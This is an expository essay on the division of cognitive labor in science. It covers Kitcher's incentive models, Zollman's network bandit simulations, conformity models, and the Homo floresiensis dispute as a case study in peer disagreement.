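Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, argue that Kitcher's and Strevens's models make unrealistic assumptions about scientists. In these models, scientists respond rationally to incentives and choose from a ready-made list of projects, knowing how many people are working on each project and what its return function is. When Muldoon and Weisberg weakened these assumptions in various ways in simulations, the original results no longer held, and under some conditions the outcome was qualitatively the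 opposite.

The worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose all 100 chemists use X-rays, and each wrongly thinks ten others have already switched to building models. Switching then looks like a poor choice, so nobody switches. Or suppose they all read the same accurate report that nobody is building models, and act on it the same day. Each sees a 0.98 percent chance of the prize from switching and 0.79 percent from staying, so all 100 switch, and the community's chance of success falls to 20 percent.

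Kitcher expected the objection that the probabilities are unknown. He replied that he was idealizing in the same way as philosophers who assign exact probabilities to theories, and that real scientists have a rough sense of when too many or too few people are using a method. This reply is fair for the philosopher-monarch. Any split between 50:50 and 80:20 gives the community in the example at least a 91 percent chance of success, so a ruler with only a rough idea of the odds would do well. Prize-seekers need more accurate estimates. If they put the ceiling of the minority method at 0.16 when it is really 0.2, none of them will ever leave X-rays. A ruler who made the same mistake would still assign 34 people to the minority method, when 36 would be best.

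Disagreement about the odds may help, as it did in Kuhn's account of theory choice. The epistemologist Alvin Goldman, whom Viola cites, pointed out that scientists often differ about which method is more likely to work, and that this could produce a good deal of variety among people who care only about the truth. Viola adds that scientists may equally well agree on a mistaken estimate and all neglect a good method.

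Goldman also thought it odd to discuss the problem as if nobody were in charge, since most modern research needs money and funding agencies can choose to pay for several approaches. Viola gives the example of the Human Brain Project, a very large European Commission program to simulate the brain on computers, working up from single neurons. In July 2014 almost 800 scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission to reconsider how it allocated the money. Many neuroscientists thought a realistic simulation was a premature goal and feared that research working down from the brain's functions would lose out. The choice was similar to the one between X-rays and toy models, except that the Commission was making it.

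He also objects that the scientists in these models change methods without any time or effort. A crystallographer who takes up model building may need weeks to prepare, and a new kind of experiment can take months of training. If switching is this demanding, a field that wants variety should arrange it early, by training doctoral students differently and by hiring people committed to different methods.

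### When company helps

Everything so far assumes that each additional person on a method adds less than the one before. Kitcher recognized that this may be unrealistic, since a method might make little progress until enough people are working on it. His second return function, for such cases, rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off once a certain fraction of the community has joined. If it would take the whole community or more to reach that point, the best policy is to put everyone on the favorite, because dissenters only weaken a field that is too small to develop even one approach.

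Larger fields have a different difficulty, which is that scientists may have no reason to leave the favored method one at a time. Suppose there are still 100 scientists and the ceilings are still 0.8 and 0.2, but each method reaches its ceiling with 15 people. On the model's assumptions, any split that gives both methods at least 15 people makes success certain. But if everyone starts on the favorite, a single defector has a 0.25 percent chance of the prize, against 0.8 percent if she stays, so no one has reason to leave alone. If four people leave together, each has a 0.88 percent chance, and others then find it worth following them until the split is 80 to 20. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can take their students with them may make a science more flexible. Lykoudis, who treated ulcers with antibiotics largely on his own, was in a position similar to the single defector's.

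Colleagues can also be valuable because they share one's concepts, techniques and journals. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, compare schools of thought to computer operating systems, which become more useful as more people adopt them and are hard to leave. They think Kitcher's competition for prizes describes what happens inside one school, where everybody agrees on which problems matter and what counts as a solution. When schools compete, a scientist wants hers to grow because a larger school makes her discoveries more important.

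In De Langhe and Greiff's simulation, each scientist has a fixed liking for each of five schools, drawn at random between 0 and 1. In every period she contributes to the school with the highest score, which is her liking for it plus c times the school's share of past output. When c is 0, size doesn't matter and the schools stay about equal. As c rises, whichever school happens to start ahead gets larger. When c is 1 or more, one school ends up with everybody, and no one can leave, because full membership adds at least 1 to its score and no liking for a rival can exceed 1. Self-interest has removed the variety that Kitcher expected it to create, which they call an "invisible backhand".

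De Langhe and Greiff also let scientists grow attached to the school they had been working in, which is a kind of standing firm. With c at 1, one school took over after 66 periods on average without such attachment and after about 390 to 520 with it, so attachment delayed the monopoly but didn't prevent it. The simulation doesn't show whether the delay was good for knowledge, because De Langhe and Greiff deliberately gave no school more merit than another.

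All these models begin with a list of existing theories or methods. Rogier De Langhe, however, argues in *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) that developing new theories draws on the same pool of labor as work on existing ones. In his model, a scientist values a contribution to a theory more highly when many colleagues currently work on it, and less highly when it has already received many contributions. The expected value is (A + 1)^α / (P + 1), where A is the number of current adherents, P is the total of past contributions, and α measures how much people gain by working together. A new theory has no adherents or contributions, so its value is 1. Scientists choose among theories with probabilities proportional to these values.

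Suppose ten scientists share one theory and α is 2. The top of the fraction is 11 squared, or 121, and it can't grow because there is nobody left to recruit. The bottom grows by ten each round. The value falls to 1 twelve rounds after full agreement begins, and from then on a new theory is the better prospect. De Langhe finds the same cycle of growth, stagnation and decline for any size of community, so no theory stays dominant forever. When α is large enough, scientists who adjust in this way produce more total value than a community with any fixed share of explorers. When α is small, the community does better if everyone always works on new theories.

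The model answers the worry that a community will lock itself into one theory, but mostly by assumption. In the model, every contribution to a theory lowers its value, and nothing can restore it. Scientists leave a theory when they have used it up, whether or not it is true, and no experimental result can count against it.

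## Simulated scientists who share results: Zollman's model of transient diversity

In Kitcher's models, scientists know roughly how promising each method is before they choose. Real scientists mostly learn this by trying the methods, and only the people who use a method produce evidence about it. If a whole field drops a method after a few misleading results, nobody is left to discover the mistake. Kevin Zollman simulated this situation by adapting a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998. Philosophers have since used his simulation, and many variations of it, to study how much disagreement a research community needs and for how long.

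### How the simulation works

Zollman's simulation is a bandit model, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler with two slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates can learn about a machine only by playing it. Zollman's scientists similarly face two methods whose success rates they don't know, such as an old treatment that cures 500 patients in every 1,000 and a new one that cures 501.

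In the 2010 version of the model, a beta distribution represents a scientist's opinion of a method. This is a curve over all possible success rates from 0 to 1, and it is higher where she thinks the true rate is more likely to lie. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β, which work like a tally of the successes and failures she has already seen. Her best estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β).

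1. Every scientist gets a random α and a random β, each between 0 and 4, for each method.
2. Each scientist picks the method with the higher estimate and tries it on 1,000 patients.
3. She sees her own result and the results of the colleagues she has links to.
4. For each result she sees, she adds the number of successes to her α for that method and the number of failures to her β. This is exactly the change that Bayes' theorem prescribes.
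5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for 10,000 rounds. The community has succeeded if everyone then uses the better method.

The scientists never use a treatment they think is worse just to learn more about it. Zollman thinks this is fairly realistic, because careers depend on current successes. Each scientist would also rather leave the exploring to a colleague, since she learns as much from the colleague's results as from her own.

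Suppose four doctors, Ana, Ben, Cora and Dan, sit around a table in that order. Ana starts with α = 2 and β = 1 for the new treatment, an estimate of 0.67, and α = 1 and β = 2 for the old one, an estimate of 0.33. She and Cora, who sits opposite her, try the new treatment, while Ben and Dan try the old one. Ana cures 508 of her 1,000 patients, Ben 502, Cora 478 and Dan 500. Cora has been unlucky, but a doctor using the new treatment would do that badly about once in 13 experiments.

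If all four share their results, Ana's α for the new treatment becomes 2 + 508 + 478 = 988 and her β becomes 1 + 492 + 522 = 1,015. Her estimate is now 988/2,003, or 0.493. Her estimate for the old treatment, calculated the same way, is 1,003/2,003, or 0.501. She and the other three give up the new treatment, because results from 2,000 patients outweigh any starting belief the simulation could have given them. After that nobody tests the new treatment, so everyone's estimate of it stays near 0.493. They will go back to it only if a run of bad results pushes their estimate of the old treatment below that. The chance of this is about 9 percent in the next round and falls as more results for the old treatment accumulate.

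Now suppose each doctor hears only from the two doctors beside her. Ana doesn't learn about Cora's 478. Her estimate for the new treatment is 510/1,003, or 0.508, so she tries it on another 1,000 patients, and Ben and Dan see the results. The better treatment is still being tested because Ana didn't hear about Cora's bad result. Nobody reasoned badly in either case, and Ana had more evidence in the one that ended worse.

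### Fewer links and slower learning

Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* used a simpler version of the model. Every scientist knows the old method's success rate and has a single credence that the new method is better. Once they have all returned to the old method, they learn nothing more about the new one, so if the new one is better, they never find out.

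He illustrates it with four medical researchers whose credences in the new treatment are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who favor it each run an experiment, and both experiments come out slightly against it. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When the researchers pool the results, even the most optimistic of them drops from 0.66 to 0.46, and they all abandon a treatment that is in fact better. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If the most optimistic researcher had known only about her own experiment, her credence would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another.

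Zollman compared three networks. In a ring, each scientist hears from two neighbors. A wheel is a ring with one member everyone hears from, whom he calls the "royal family" after Bala and Goyal. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. He ran each network 10,000 times at each group size, and the new method was better in every run. The ring did best at every size and the complete network did worst. With ten scientists, 1,000 trials each per round and success rates of 0.500 and 0.501, a complete network settles on the better method in about 89 percent of runs and a ring in about 97 percent.

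He then tried every possible network of three to six people. Density, the share of possible links that exist, best predicted success, and denser networks succeeded less often. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one of them would have split the group in two. The five fastest were missing at most three of the possible links. All the six-person networks succeeded between about 80 and 90 percent of the time, but their average time to success ranged from around 200 rounds to well over 1,000.

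Disappointing results change more minds in a dense network. Zollman found that about four times as many people switched in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one after a disappointing round with the new method. The complete network was also almost three times as likely to lose its last remaining tester in the next round, partly because sharing had already pulled everyone's credence closer to 0.5.

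The extra reliability takes more time, and Zollman says that neither reliability nor speed matters more in general. The comparison also covers only worlds in which the new method is better. If the old method is better, every connected group eventually returns to it, but a sparse network takes longer. Suppose that only one new method in twenty is an improvement (the figure is invented). The ring's eight-point advantage then applies to one case in twenty, or 0.4 points overall, while the community learns more slowly in all twenty.

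Zollman saw his result as an alternative to Kitcher's account, in which scientists pursue theories they think are wrong in the hope of a large prize. In Zollman's model, scientists all work on what they think is best, and they continue to differ because they have seen different evidence.

### Stubborn starting beliefs

The 2010 simulations added a second way to keep a community from giving up too soon, which is to make its members hard to persuade. The larger α and β are, the more firmly a scientist holds her opinion. When they range from 0 to 4, a single experiment settles what she thinks. Zollman raised the top of the range in steps into the thousands, so many of his scientists began as though they had already seen several thousand patients.

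Suppose Ana starts with α = 3,600 and β = 3,400 for the new treatment, an estimate of 0.514, and with 3,500 and 3,500 for the old one. After hearing everybody's results, including Cora's, she estimates 0.510 for the new treatment and 0.500 for the old. She carries on with the new treatment, although the same data made the open-minded Ana give it up.

Zollman ran this with seven scientists in a ring, a wheel and a complete network. With a top value of 1,000, the results were similar to before. At around 3,000, the three networks did about equally well, but slightly worse than the best network did at either extreme. At still higher values the order reversed, and the complete network was by far the best.

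The ring had become worse because its members often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. Stubbornness also makes scientists who are wrong slower to change their minds. Suppose Dan starts with α = 2,000 and β = 6,000 for the new treatment, an estimate of 0.25. He would have to see results from about two million patients treated with it before his estimate reached 0.5. In a ring, his two neighbors report at most 2,000 such patients a round, so this takes at least 1,000 rounds. It may take longer, because one of those neighbors may not switch to the new treatment until Dan does. In a complete network with six colleagues using the new treatment, it takes about 330 rounds.

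Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, and that either poor communication or stubborn members can provide it. A community with both may never agree.

In this model, each scientist works on whichever method she thinks is better, so belief and pursuit always go together. Ana's stubborn belief is useful to the others only because it keeps her treating patients with the new method. If she had lowered her estimate to 0.493 and continued the trials anyway, Ben and Dan would have received the same data. The simulation therefore supports continuing work on both methods, but it can't show that anyone has to stand firm in her beliefs for that to happen.

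### Good reasoners and good groups

In *The Independence Thesis* (2011), Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks named the general idea behind such results. Their thesis is that rational individuals can form irrational groups, and that irrational individuals can form rational groups. If both claims are true, we can't work out how a community should be organized just from how a good scientist reasons, or the other way round. They complain that philosophers often do this, for example by showing that Bayesian reasoning suits an isolated scientist and concluding that every member of a scientific community should use it.

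They model scientists on a network facing a bandit problem, as Zollman did, but allow them any rule for choosing what to do next. They argue that there are many independence theses, some true and some false, depending on how one judges a person or a group. Two of their theorems support the more surprising claim that a good group may consist mostly of bad reasoners. On certain standards of reliability, the right advice for a community might permit or even require every researcher to use a method that would be irrational for someone working alone.

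A rule that is bad for one scientist can help a group. A scientist who works alone and tests the same method forever, whatever the results, ends up with the better of two methods only if she happened to start with it. But if a field has one such scientist on each method, both methods keep being tested even after a run of bad luck, and everyone else can go on comparing them until the difference is clear.

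Zollman's simulation is weaker support for the claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups. His scientists update their beliefs perfectly but choose their next action short-sightedly. A doctor who cared about her patients over the next thirty years would sometimes try a treatment she thought slightly worse, even if she had no colleagues. So part of the complete network's failure comes from individuals who aren't fully rational.

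Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, doubt the other claim, at least when people use it to explain real cases. One of their main examples is the information cascade, in which people copy those who acted before them. Suppose a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles, and each person draws three in private and then announces a guess. You draw two blue and one red, but everyone before you has said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, so you should say "red" too, and so will everyone after you. Later draws no longer affect the group's opinion, and the group can settle on the wrong color. A person who announced her own draw instead of following the others would look irrational but would help everyone after her. Rich and Liu argue that it is more fruitful to see such cases as cooperation in the search for knowledge.

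Their suggestion applies well to the scientist who keeps testing an unpopular method. She is irrational only if she wants the best short-run results for herself. If she wants to find out which method is better so that the whole field can use it, her choice is sensible, and she resembles the scientists Kitcher called altruistically rational.

### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman wrote in 2007 that the ring beat the complete network whatever the difference between the methods. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor tested this claim by running the model over a much wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). They varied the better method's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the size of the community from 4 to 100, and the number of trials per round from one to several thousand. They found that the ring's advantage over the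 complete network, which they call the Zollman effect, vanishes over most of this range.

With ten scientists and 1,000 trials each per round, the advantage shrinks quickly as the better method improves. One reason is that a single experiment becomes less likely to mislead. At 0.501 it is almost as likely to mislead as to inform, as shown in the middle column of the table, which follows from the binomial distribution.

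| Better method's success rate (the other's is 0.500) | Chance that 1,000 trials of it give under 500 successes | Ring's advantage over complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | about 8 points |
| 0.510 | 25% | under 2 points |
| 0.525 | 5% | none |

The ring's advantage is larger when experiments are small, because small samples mislead more often, and smaller when communities are large, because they collect so much data that bad luck averages out. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 0.501, the complete network succeeded in 99.12 percent of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring succeeded in 100 percent and took 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting in which the complete network was more reliable than the ring, so Zollman may have been right that there is none. But in most settings the ring is slower and has no detectable benefit.

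They conclude that restricting communication could help only where inquiry is difficult, with few researchers, little data and methods that perform almost equally well. They allow that some real sciences may be like this, but argue that nobody knows which communities the model fits, so the result should make us somewhat less worried about scientists who share too much.

Sparse networks help mostly in settings where a mistake does little harm. A community that settles on a treatment with a success rate of 0.500 when it could have had 0.501 loses one cure per thousand patients. This can add up over millions of patients, but it is far less than was at stake in the ulcer case that Zollman used to motivate the model. In the Beijing trial, the antibiotic healed about three times as many ulcers as the placebo. Scientists in the simulation would notice a difference that large within a round or two,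 whatever their network.

Hardly any ulcer researchers ran such trials, but the simulation's assumptions mostly rule out this problem. It gives scientists random starting beliefs, so about half begin on each method. In a group of ten, the chance that nobody starts on the better one is about one in a thousand. Zollman thought both theories of ulcers were under consideration until Palmer's study in 1954, but Radomski and colleagues found little sign that anyone was still pursuing the bacterial theory by then. If they are right, sharing results with fewer colleagues would have made little difference, because there were hardly any results to share.

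Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to tell scientists to share less data exactly when data are scarce. They think it would be better for a field to demand more evidence before it accepts or rejects a theory, or to have members who continue to investigate both theories when one looks less promising. Both remedies let everyone use all the data.

Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman had already simulated the second remedy in 2016. Their eight scientists use the method with the best average so far, but with some fixed probability they try the other one instead. When Rosenstock and colleagues re-ran the model, the ring did better than the complete network if scientists explored 5 percent of the time, but worse if they explored 35 percent of the time. These scientists accept the evidence about which method is better even when they try the other one, so they aren't stubborn. Once they explore enough,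 the community no longer gains from limiting who shares results with whom. In this model too, the networks differed less when the better method was more obviously better.

But someone has to be willing to explore. Zollman's 2025 review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes exploration as a public good, because the explorer puts up with a method that is probably worse while the whole group benefits from what she learns. Individuals left to themselves may therefore explore too little.

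### Pressure to conform

Scientists in these models care only about results. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor 2018) adds a preference for doing what one's colleagues do. One of the cases that motivated it is that of Charles Maitland, a British physician in the early eighteenth century. In Turkey he had overseen the variolation of Lady Mary Wortley Montagu's son, which protected the boy from smallpox by putting infected pus into a small scratch. Maitland knew that variolation worked, but back in England he hesitated to perform it in front of other physicians.

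In their model, a scientist scores method A by adding k(a − b) to her estimate of its success rate, where a is the number of her neighbors who used A in the last round, b is the number who used B, and k is the strength of her wish to conform. She scores B in the same way, with a and b swapped, and uses the method with the higher score.

Even a small k can outweigh the evidence. In one set of simulations, the two methods had success rates of 0.50 and 0.55, and k was 0.1. If a scientist has one more neighbor using the worse method than the better one, the worse method's score rises by 0.1 and the better one's falls by 0.1. She will then use the better method only if she thinks its success rate is more than 0.2 higher, although the real difference is 0.05. Across random networks of ten scientists, 96 percent of communities settled on the better method when k was 0, but only 55 percent did when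 k was 0.1, which is close to chance. With five methods, communities found the best one more than 88 percent of the time without pressure to conform and 19 percent of the time when k was 0.5.

Under strong pressure, scientists' actions no longer show what they think. When k was 1, all ten scientists used the same method in 99 percent of runs, but they also agreed about which method was better in only about 16 percent. In some of these communities, everyone used the worse method while several members privately and correctly believed the other was better. These members are steadfast in the sense that matters to epistemologists, but they don't help their colleagues, because they never run the experiments that might persuade them.

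Ring networks did best, with 87 percent of groups choosing the better method when k was 0.1, compared with 57 percent of groups in wheels. When a scientist in a ring has one neighbor using each method, the two pressures cancel and she can follow her evidence. The scientist at the center of a wheel influences everyone else but is also under pressure from all of them.

Weatherall and O'Connor also let scientists occasionally ignore their colleagues and do what they thought best. When scientists did this often enough, accurate beliefs spread again. In complete networks, combining this behavior with a strong wish to conform could even improve results, because it kept the whole group from converging at once and some people held minority views for longer.

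Weatherall and O'Connor regard the general harm from conformity as robust because it appeared in almost all the settings they tried. They are more cautious about the historical case, since Maitland's colleagues may have been conforming, but they may also have had such strong prior beliefs against variolation that no evidence from Lady Mary would have changed their minds.

### A general principle, and the evidence from people

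Zollman's model is one of many in which groups do better when they agree more slowly. Angere and Olsson, who work with a different Bayesian simulation of communication, review four earlier studies that found dense communication harmful. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024) claim more generally that any mechanism that extends the transient diversity of solutions in a group will improve the group's final solution, though it will take longer to reach.

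They support this with six families of models from philosophy, psychology, biology and the study of organizations. One example is James March's 1991 model of a firm, in which employees learn the firm's beliefs and the firm learns from employees whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. March found that firms did better when employees were slower to adopt the firm's beliefs, because the firm still had something to learn from them. Other models get the same benefit from sparse networks, errors in copying, reluctance to abandon one's own solution for one only slightly better, or mild distrust of outsiders.

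Smaldino and colleagues also distinguish two behaviors that people call conformity. One is matching one's neighbors under social pressure, which reduces variety and makes groups perform worse, as it usually did in Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations. The other is asking a few colleagues and copying a solution only when several of them have reached it. A person who does this can do very well, because she searches on her own until then.

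Their principle is a useful summary, but the word "any" makes it too strong. Rosenstock and colleagues found many settings in which extra diversity brought no detectable gain, and Zollman's stubborn scientists in a ring did worse. Smaldino and colleagues accept that simple problems are an exception and that the mechanisms' effects may not add together. They could also reply that the diversity in Zollman's stubborn ring wasn't transient, because it still hadn't ended when the simulation stopped. But then one can tell whether diversity was the helpful kind only after seeing whether the group eventually agreed, which makes the principle hard to use for a field that is still arguing.

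All the models they review make favorable assumptions. The problem is well specified, everyone can tell which of two solutions is better, and team members have the same goals and share what they know honestly. Rosenstock and colleagues mention a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some members simply try to win the community over to their own view, and in that model well-connected communities did better than sparse ones.

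Experiments with people give mixed results. Winter Mason and colleagues found in 2008 that fully connected groups did best on a problem with one good solution, while groups with fewer links did better on a harder problem with several tempting but inferior solutions. In a game by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, players combined ingredients into ever better potions, and an early success could lead a group into a dead end. None of the fully connected groups escaped, but more than half of the partially connected ones did.

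Mason and Duncan Watts then ran a larger study in 2012, and fully connected groups did best even on complex problems. Smaldino and colleagues explain that the players kept a variety of strategies although they could all see one another's results. A later experiment on a similar task suggested that this happens because people notice where their neighbors have already searched and avoid searching there. This explanation is plausible, and it weakens the case for restricting communication among real scientists, who presumably also notice when a topic is crowded. Zollman's simulated scientists ignore how many colleagues are already using a method.

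In his 2025 review, Zollman describes two ways of testing a simulation against data. Researchers can check whether individuals behave as the model assumes, for instance whether they average their opinions with those around them, or whether groups end up where the model predicts, even if the individuals get there differently. He thinks the models and experiments on search consistently favor diversity when problems are difficult. He counts the 2012 study by Mason and Watts as support, but Smaldino and colleagues report that it favored full connection. The agreement is therefore probably less complete than he suggests.

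He also warns that keeping a community diverse slows consensus and that some ways of doing it tend to produce lasting polarization. Many of the field's predictions about groups remain untested, and for some social processes modelers still have to rely on their best guesses. The group experiments on search that he cites used landscape problems, in which people look for the best of a great many options, while the bandit experiments he cites tested people working alone.

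## The dispute over Homo floresiensis, and simulations of standing firm against meeting halfway

Zollman's simulated scientists share their results but not their opinions, so they never have to decide how to respond when a colleague with the same evidence disagrees. Real scientists often face that decision. In *The value of epistemic disagreement in scientific practice*, De Cruz and De Smedt (2013) defend standing firm with a case from paleoanthropology, the study of extinct humans and their relatives. Two groups of researchers examined the same small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores. One group concluded that the skeletons belonged to an unknown species, and the other thought they belonged to modern humans with a growth disorder.

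### The bones from Flores

In 2003 Australian and Indonesian researchers found bones in Liang Bua, a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores. The best skeleton, LB1, belonged to an adult about 1.06 meters tall, whose brain was only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. In 2004 the researchers announced a new species, *Homo floresiensis*, soon nicknamed the "hobbit". They proposed that it descended from *Homo erectus*, a much larger human relative that had reached Indonesia by about 1.9 million years ago, and that its ancestors had shrunk after settling on Flores. Large mammals often shrink on islands, and Flores also had dwarf relatives of the elephant.

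Skeptics found it odd that a small-brained species had a large-brained ancestor, since human brains had generally grown over time. When other mammals shrink on islands, their brains usually shrink less than their bodies, so LB1's brain seemed too small even for an island dwarf. The youngest bones also appeared to be only about 16,000 years old, and the stone tools found with them looked advanced. The skeptics thought LB1 was a modern human with dwarfism and microcephaly, a term for disorders that leave a person with a very small brain. Some proposed particular conditions, such as a form of cretinism caused by thyroid failure, which is not uncommon on Indonesian islands.

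Both sides could explain almost every observation. The excavators attributed LB1's lopsided face to the weight of the soil, and the skeptics attributed it to disease. To explain why all the skeletons in the cave were small, the skeptics suggested that a community had buried its diseased members together. Supporters of the new species answered that the skeletons showed no sign of burial. They also thought the most advanced-looking tools, the long thin blades, were accidental by-products of a simple way of breaking stone.

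De Cruz and De Smedt count the two sides as epistemic peers because they had similar expertise and access to the same bones and published data. But most supporters of the new species came from paleontology and archaeology, while most skeptics were physical anthropologists with a clinical or genetic background. In *Saga of the hobbit highlights a science in crisis*, published in The Conversation, a paleoanthropologist wrote that people enter the field from many disciplines, sometimes with very different standards of evidence. The discoverers also stood to gain prestige and funding from a new species. De Cruz and De Smedt think this should have lowered everyone's confidence in the new species a little, although researchers who had no part in the excavation accepted it too.

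### What the refusal to yield produced

The philosopher Derek Turner argued that scientists should suspend judgment when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. De Cruz and De Smedt disagree because they think the Flores researchers learned more by holding on to their positions.

Researchers who considered the Flores fossils a new species pointed out that the wrist bones resembled an ape's. Skeptics replied that some people with cretinism have similar wrists. Supporters then compared the skeletons with those of people who had cretinism, and found that LB1's brain was too small, and the Flores people's feet too long relative to their thigh bones, to fit that diagnosis. The comparison would not have been needed if everyone had agreed from the start.

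Each side also had reason to look for evidence that its opponents would accept. In 2010 researchers reported million-year-old stone tools on Flores. The date relied on radioactive decay, which both sides trusted, and it meant that somebody had lived on the island long enough for a separate species to evolve there. Skeletons from the Pacific island of Palau complicated matters for both sides. They belonged to small-bodied modern humans who lived there between about 2,900 and 900 years ago, but they had some primitive features. This raised the possibility that the Flores people were small but healthy modern humans, though the Palau brains were more than twice the size of LB1's.

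The dispute also led people to recheck what they had taken for granted. Researchers who studied extinct dwarf hippopotamuses found that brain size doesn't follow body size as simply as the skeptics had assumed, so LB1's brain might not be too small. Other researchers compared LB1's skull to the skulls of living people with microcephaly and found that its proportions fell outside their range.

De Cruz and De Smedt add that opponents are a good remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favor evidence for what one already believes. Each camp accused the other of selecting convenient features without noticing that it did the same. Supporters of the new species had not considered that disease could produce a primitive-looking wrist until the skeptics raised the possibility. De Cruz and De Smedt conclude that a scientist does best if she doesn't immediately defer to a peer but stays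 open to the peer's evidence and arguments.

The case is persuasive evidence that critics are valuable, but nobody can compare it with a version of the dispute in which all the researchers lowered their confidence in 2004 and still kept studying the bones.

### How the dispute stands now

In 2013 De Cruz and De Smedt listed evidence that could settle the dispute. DNA would have settled it, but none had survived in the warm, damp cave. A disease that explained all of LB1's features would have supported the skeptics, while fossils showing that the small body evolved on Flores long before modern humans reached Asia would have supported the claim of a new species.

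In 2016, researchers reported fossils close to that description from Mata Menge, another site on Flores. They were part of a jaw and six teeth, about 700,000 years old and at least as small as those from Liang Bua. The New York Times (2024) reported that the same team had since found part of an upper arm, which they thought came from an adult about 100 centimeters tall. Modern humans evolved only about 195,000 years ago, so these fossils can't be from modern humans with a disease.

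Later dating also weakened one of the skeptics' original reasons for doubt. It put the Liang Bua bones between 100,000 and 60,000 years old, while the earliest traces of modern humans' fires on Flores described in The Scientist's *Gap Between "Hobbits" and Modern Humans Narrows* are about 41,000 years old.

Accounts differ on when the matter was settled. According to The Scientist's *Oldest-Known “Hobbit”-like Fossils Found*, two 2009 studies had largely settled it, four years before De Cruz and De Smedt described the question as unresolved. *Why disagree?*, a post on the philosophy of science blog Extinct, described a consensus that was still forming in 2017. Researchers now mostly argue about other questions. In *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities*, Veatch, Alamsyah and colleagues (2026) assume that *Homo floresiensis* was an extinct species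 and investigate what it could do. According to the University of Tübingen's *New evidence challenges big-game hunting and fire-use by Homo floresiensis* (2026), their findings cast doubt on claims that it hunted dwarf elephants and made fire.

Scientists still dispute the ancestry of *Homo floresiensis*. Yousuke Kaifu of the Mata Menge team thinks it descended from *Homo erectus*. Matthew Tocheri, who studied the wrist bones, told The New York Times that "the evidence for this idea is very weak". Another possibility is that its ancestors were already tiny when they left Africa. Deborah Argue of the Australian National University was not convinced that the Mata Menge fossils belong to *H. floresiensis*.

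It is hard to say how much the skeptics' stubbornness contributed to this outcome. People who believed in the new species had reason to look for older fossils of its ancestors whatever the skeptics thought. The skeptics' clearest contribution was to make others carry out the medical comparisons. The skeptics could have done this by raising the possibility of disease and working on it, even if they had given it a credence of 0.2.

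*The Mix Matters*, a 2025 preprint by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, similarly argues that De Cruz and De Smedt confuse belief with inquiry. Finding new evidence and rechecking old evidence are activities, so the benefits come from persisting with a line of research, not from staying confident.

De Cruz and De Smedt could reply that belief affects how people work. They cite psychological research suggesting that people look harder for flaws in evidence against their own views, and reason better when they have to argue with opponents. A scientist with no opinion might let a weak argument pass. This is a reasonable reply, but lawyers can find flaws in the other side's case without believing their clients. A test of what belief contributes would have to vary it separately from the work.

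### Averaging opinions

Igor Douven made an influential attempt to simulate peer disagreement in 2010, which Justin and colleagues reproduce and criticize. Each scientist in his simulation has an opinion about some quantity, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. In every round she takes a new measurement of the quantity, which is off by a random amount up to some limit, and then updates her opinion:

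new opinion = α × (average opinion) + (1 − α) × (new measurement)

The average includes her own opinion and those of any colleagues within a distance ε of hers. The weight α, unrelated to the α in Zollman's tallies, determines how much this average counts relative to the new measurement. Douven's steadfast scientists have α = 0.5 and ε = 0, which means they listen to nobody. His conciliating scientists have α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

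Suppose a steadfast scientist and a group of conciliators all start out 0.4 too high. Apart from measurement noise, the steadfast scientist's error halves each round and is about 0.025 after four rounds, while the conciliators' error shrinks by only a tenth each round and is still 0.26. But the steadfast scientist's opinion keeps fluctuating, because each new measurement makes up half of it. The conciliators let each measurement count for a tenth and also average out one another's errors, so in the long run they end up much closer to the truth.

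Douven concluded that the right response to a peer who disagrees depends on whether one cares more about speed or accuracy, and doubted that there is anything general to say about what people should do.

However, his conciliators not only listen to colleagues but also give much less weight to new measurements than his other group does. The table separates the effects of these two differences for ten scientists whose opinions are close enough for them to listen to one another, with measurements that are off by up to 0.1. I calculated the figures from Douven's rule, and the typical error is one standard deviation.

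| Weight on existing opinions (α) | Listens to colleagues | Rounds to remove 90% of a starting error | Typical error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Douven's steadfast scientists) | no | 4 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | yes | 4 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 | no | 22 | 0.013 |
| 0.9 (Douven's conciliators) | yes | 22 | 0.007 |

In both pairs of rows, listening to colleagues makes the scientists more accurate without slowing them down. Only the larger α slows them. When Justin and colleagues reran the simulation with α at 0.5 for everyone, conciliators were at least as accurate as steadfast scientists, and speed depended mainly on α. They see little reason to give conciliators an α of 0.9, since scientists with that α would almost ignore their own research.

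The updating rule is also odd. A steadfast scientist whose first three measurements are 0.5 and whose fourth is 0.9 moves from 0.5 to 0.7, although the average of her four measurements is 0.6. When Justin and colleagues let the scientists remember earlier measurements and used a more realistic kind of noise, the conciliators' advantage in accuracy shrank but didn't disappear. Douven's conciliators also ignore anyone whose opinion is more than 0.1 from their own, so they compromise only with people who nearly agree with them.

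### Separating belief from choice of work

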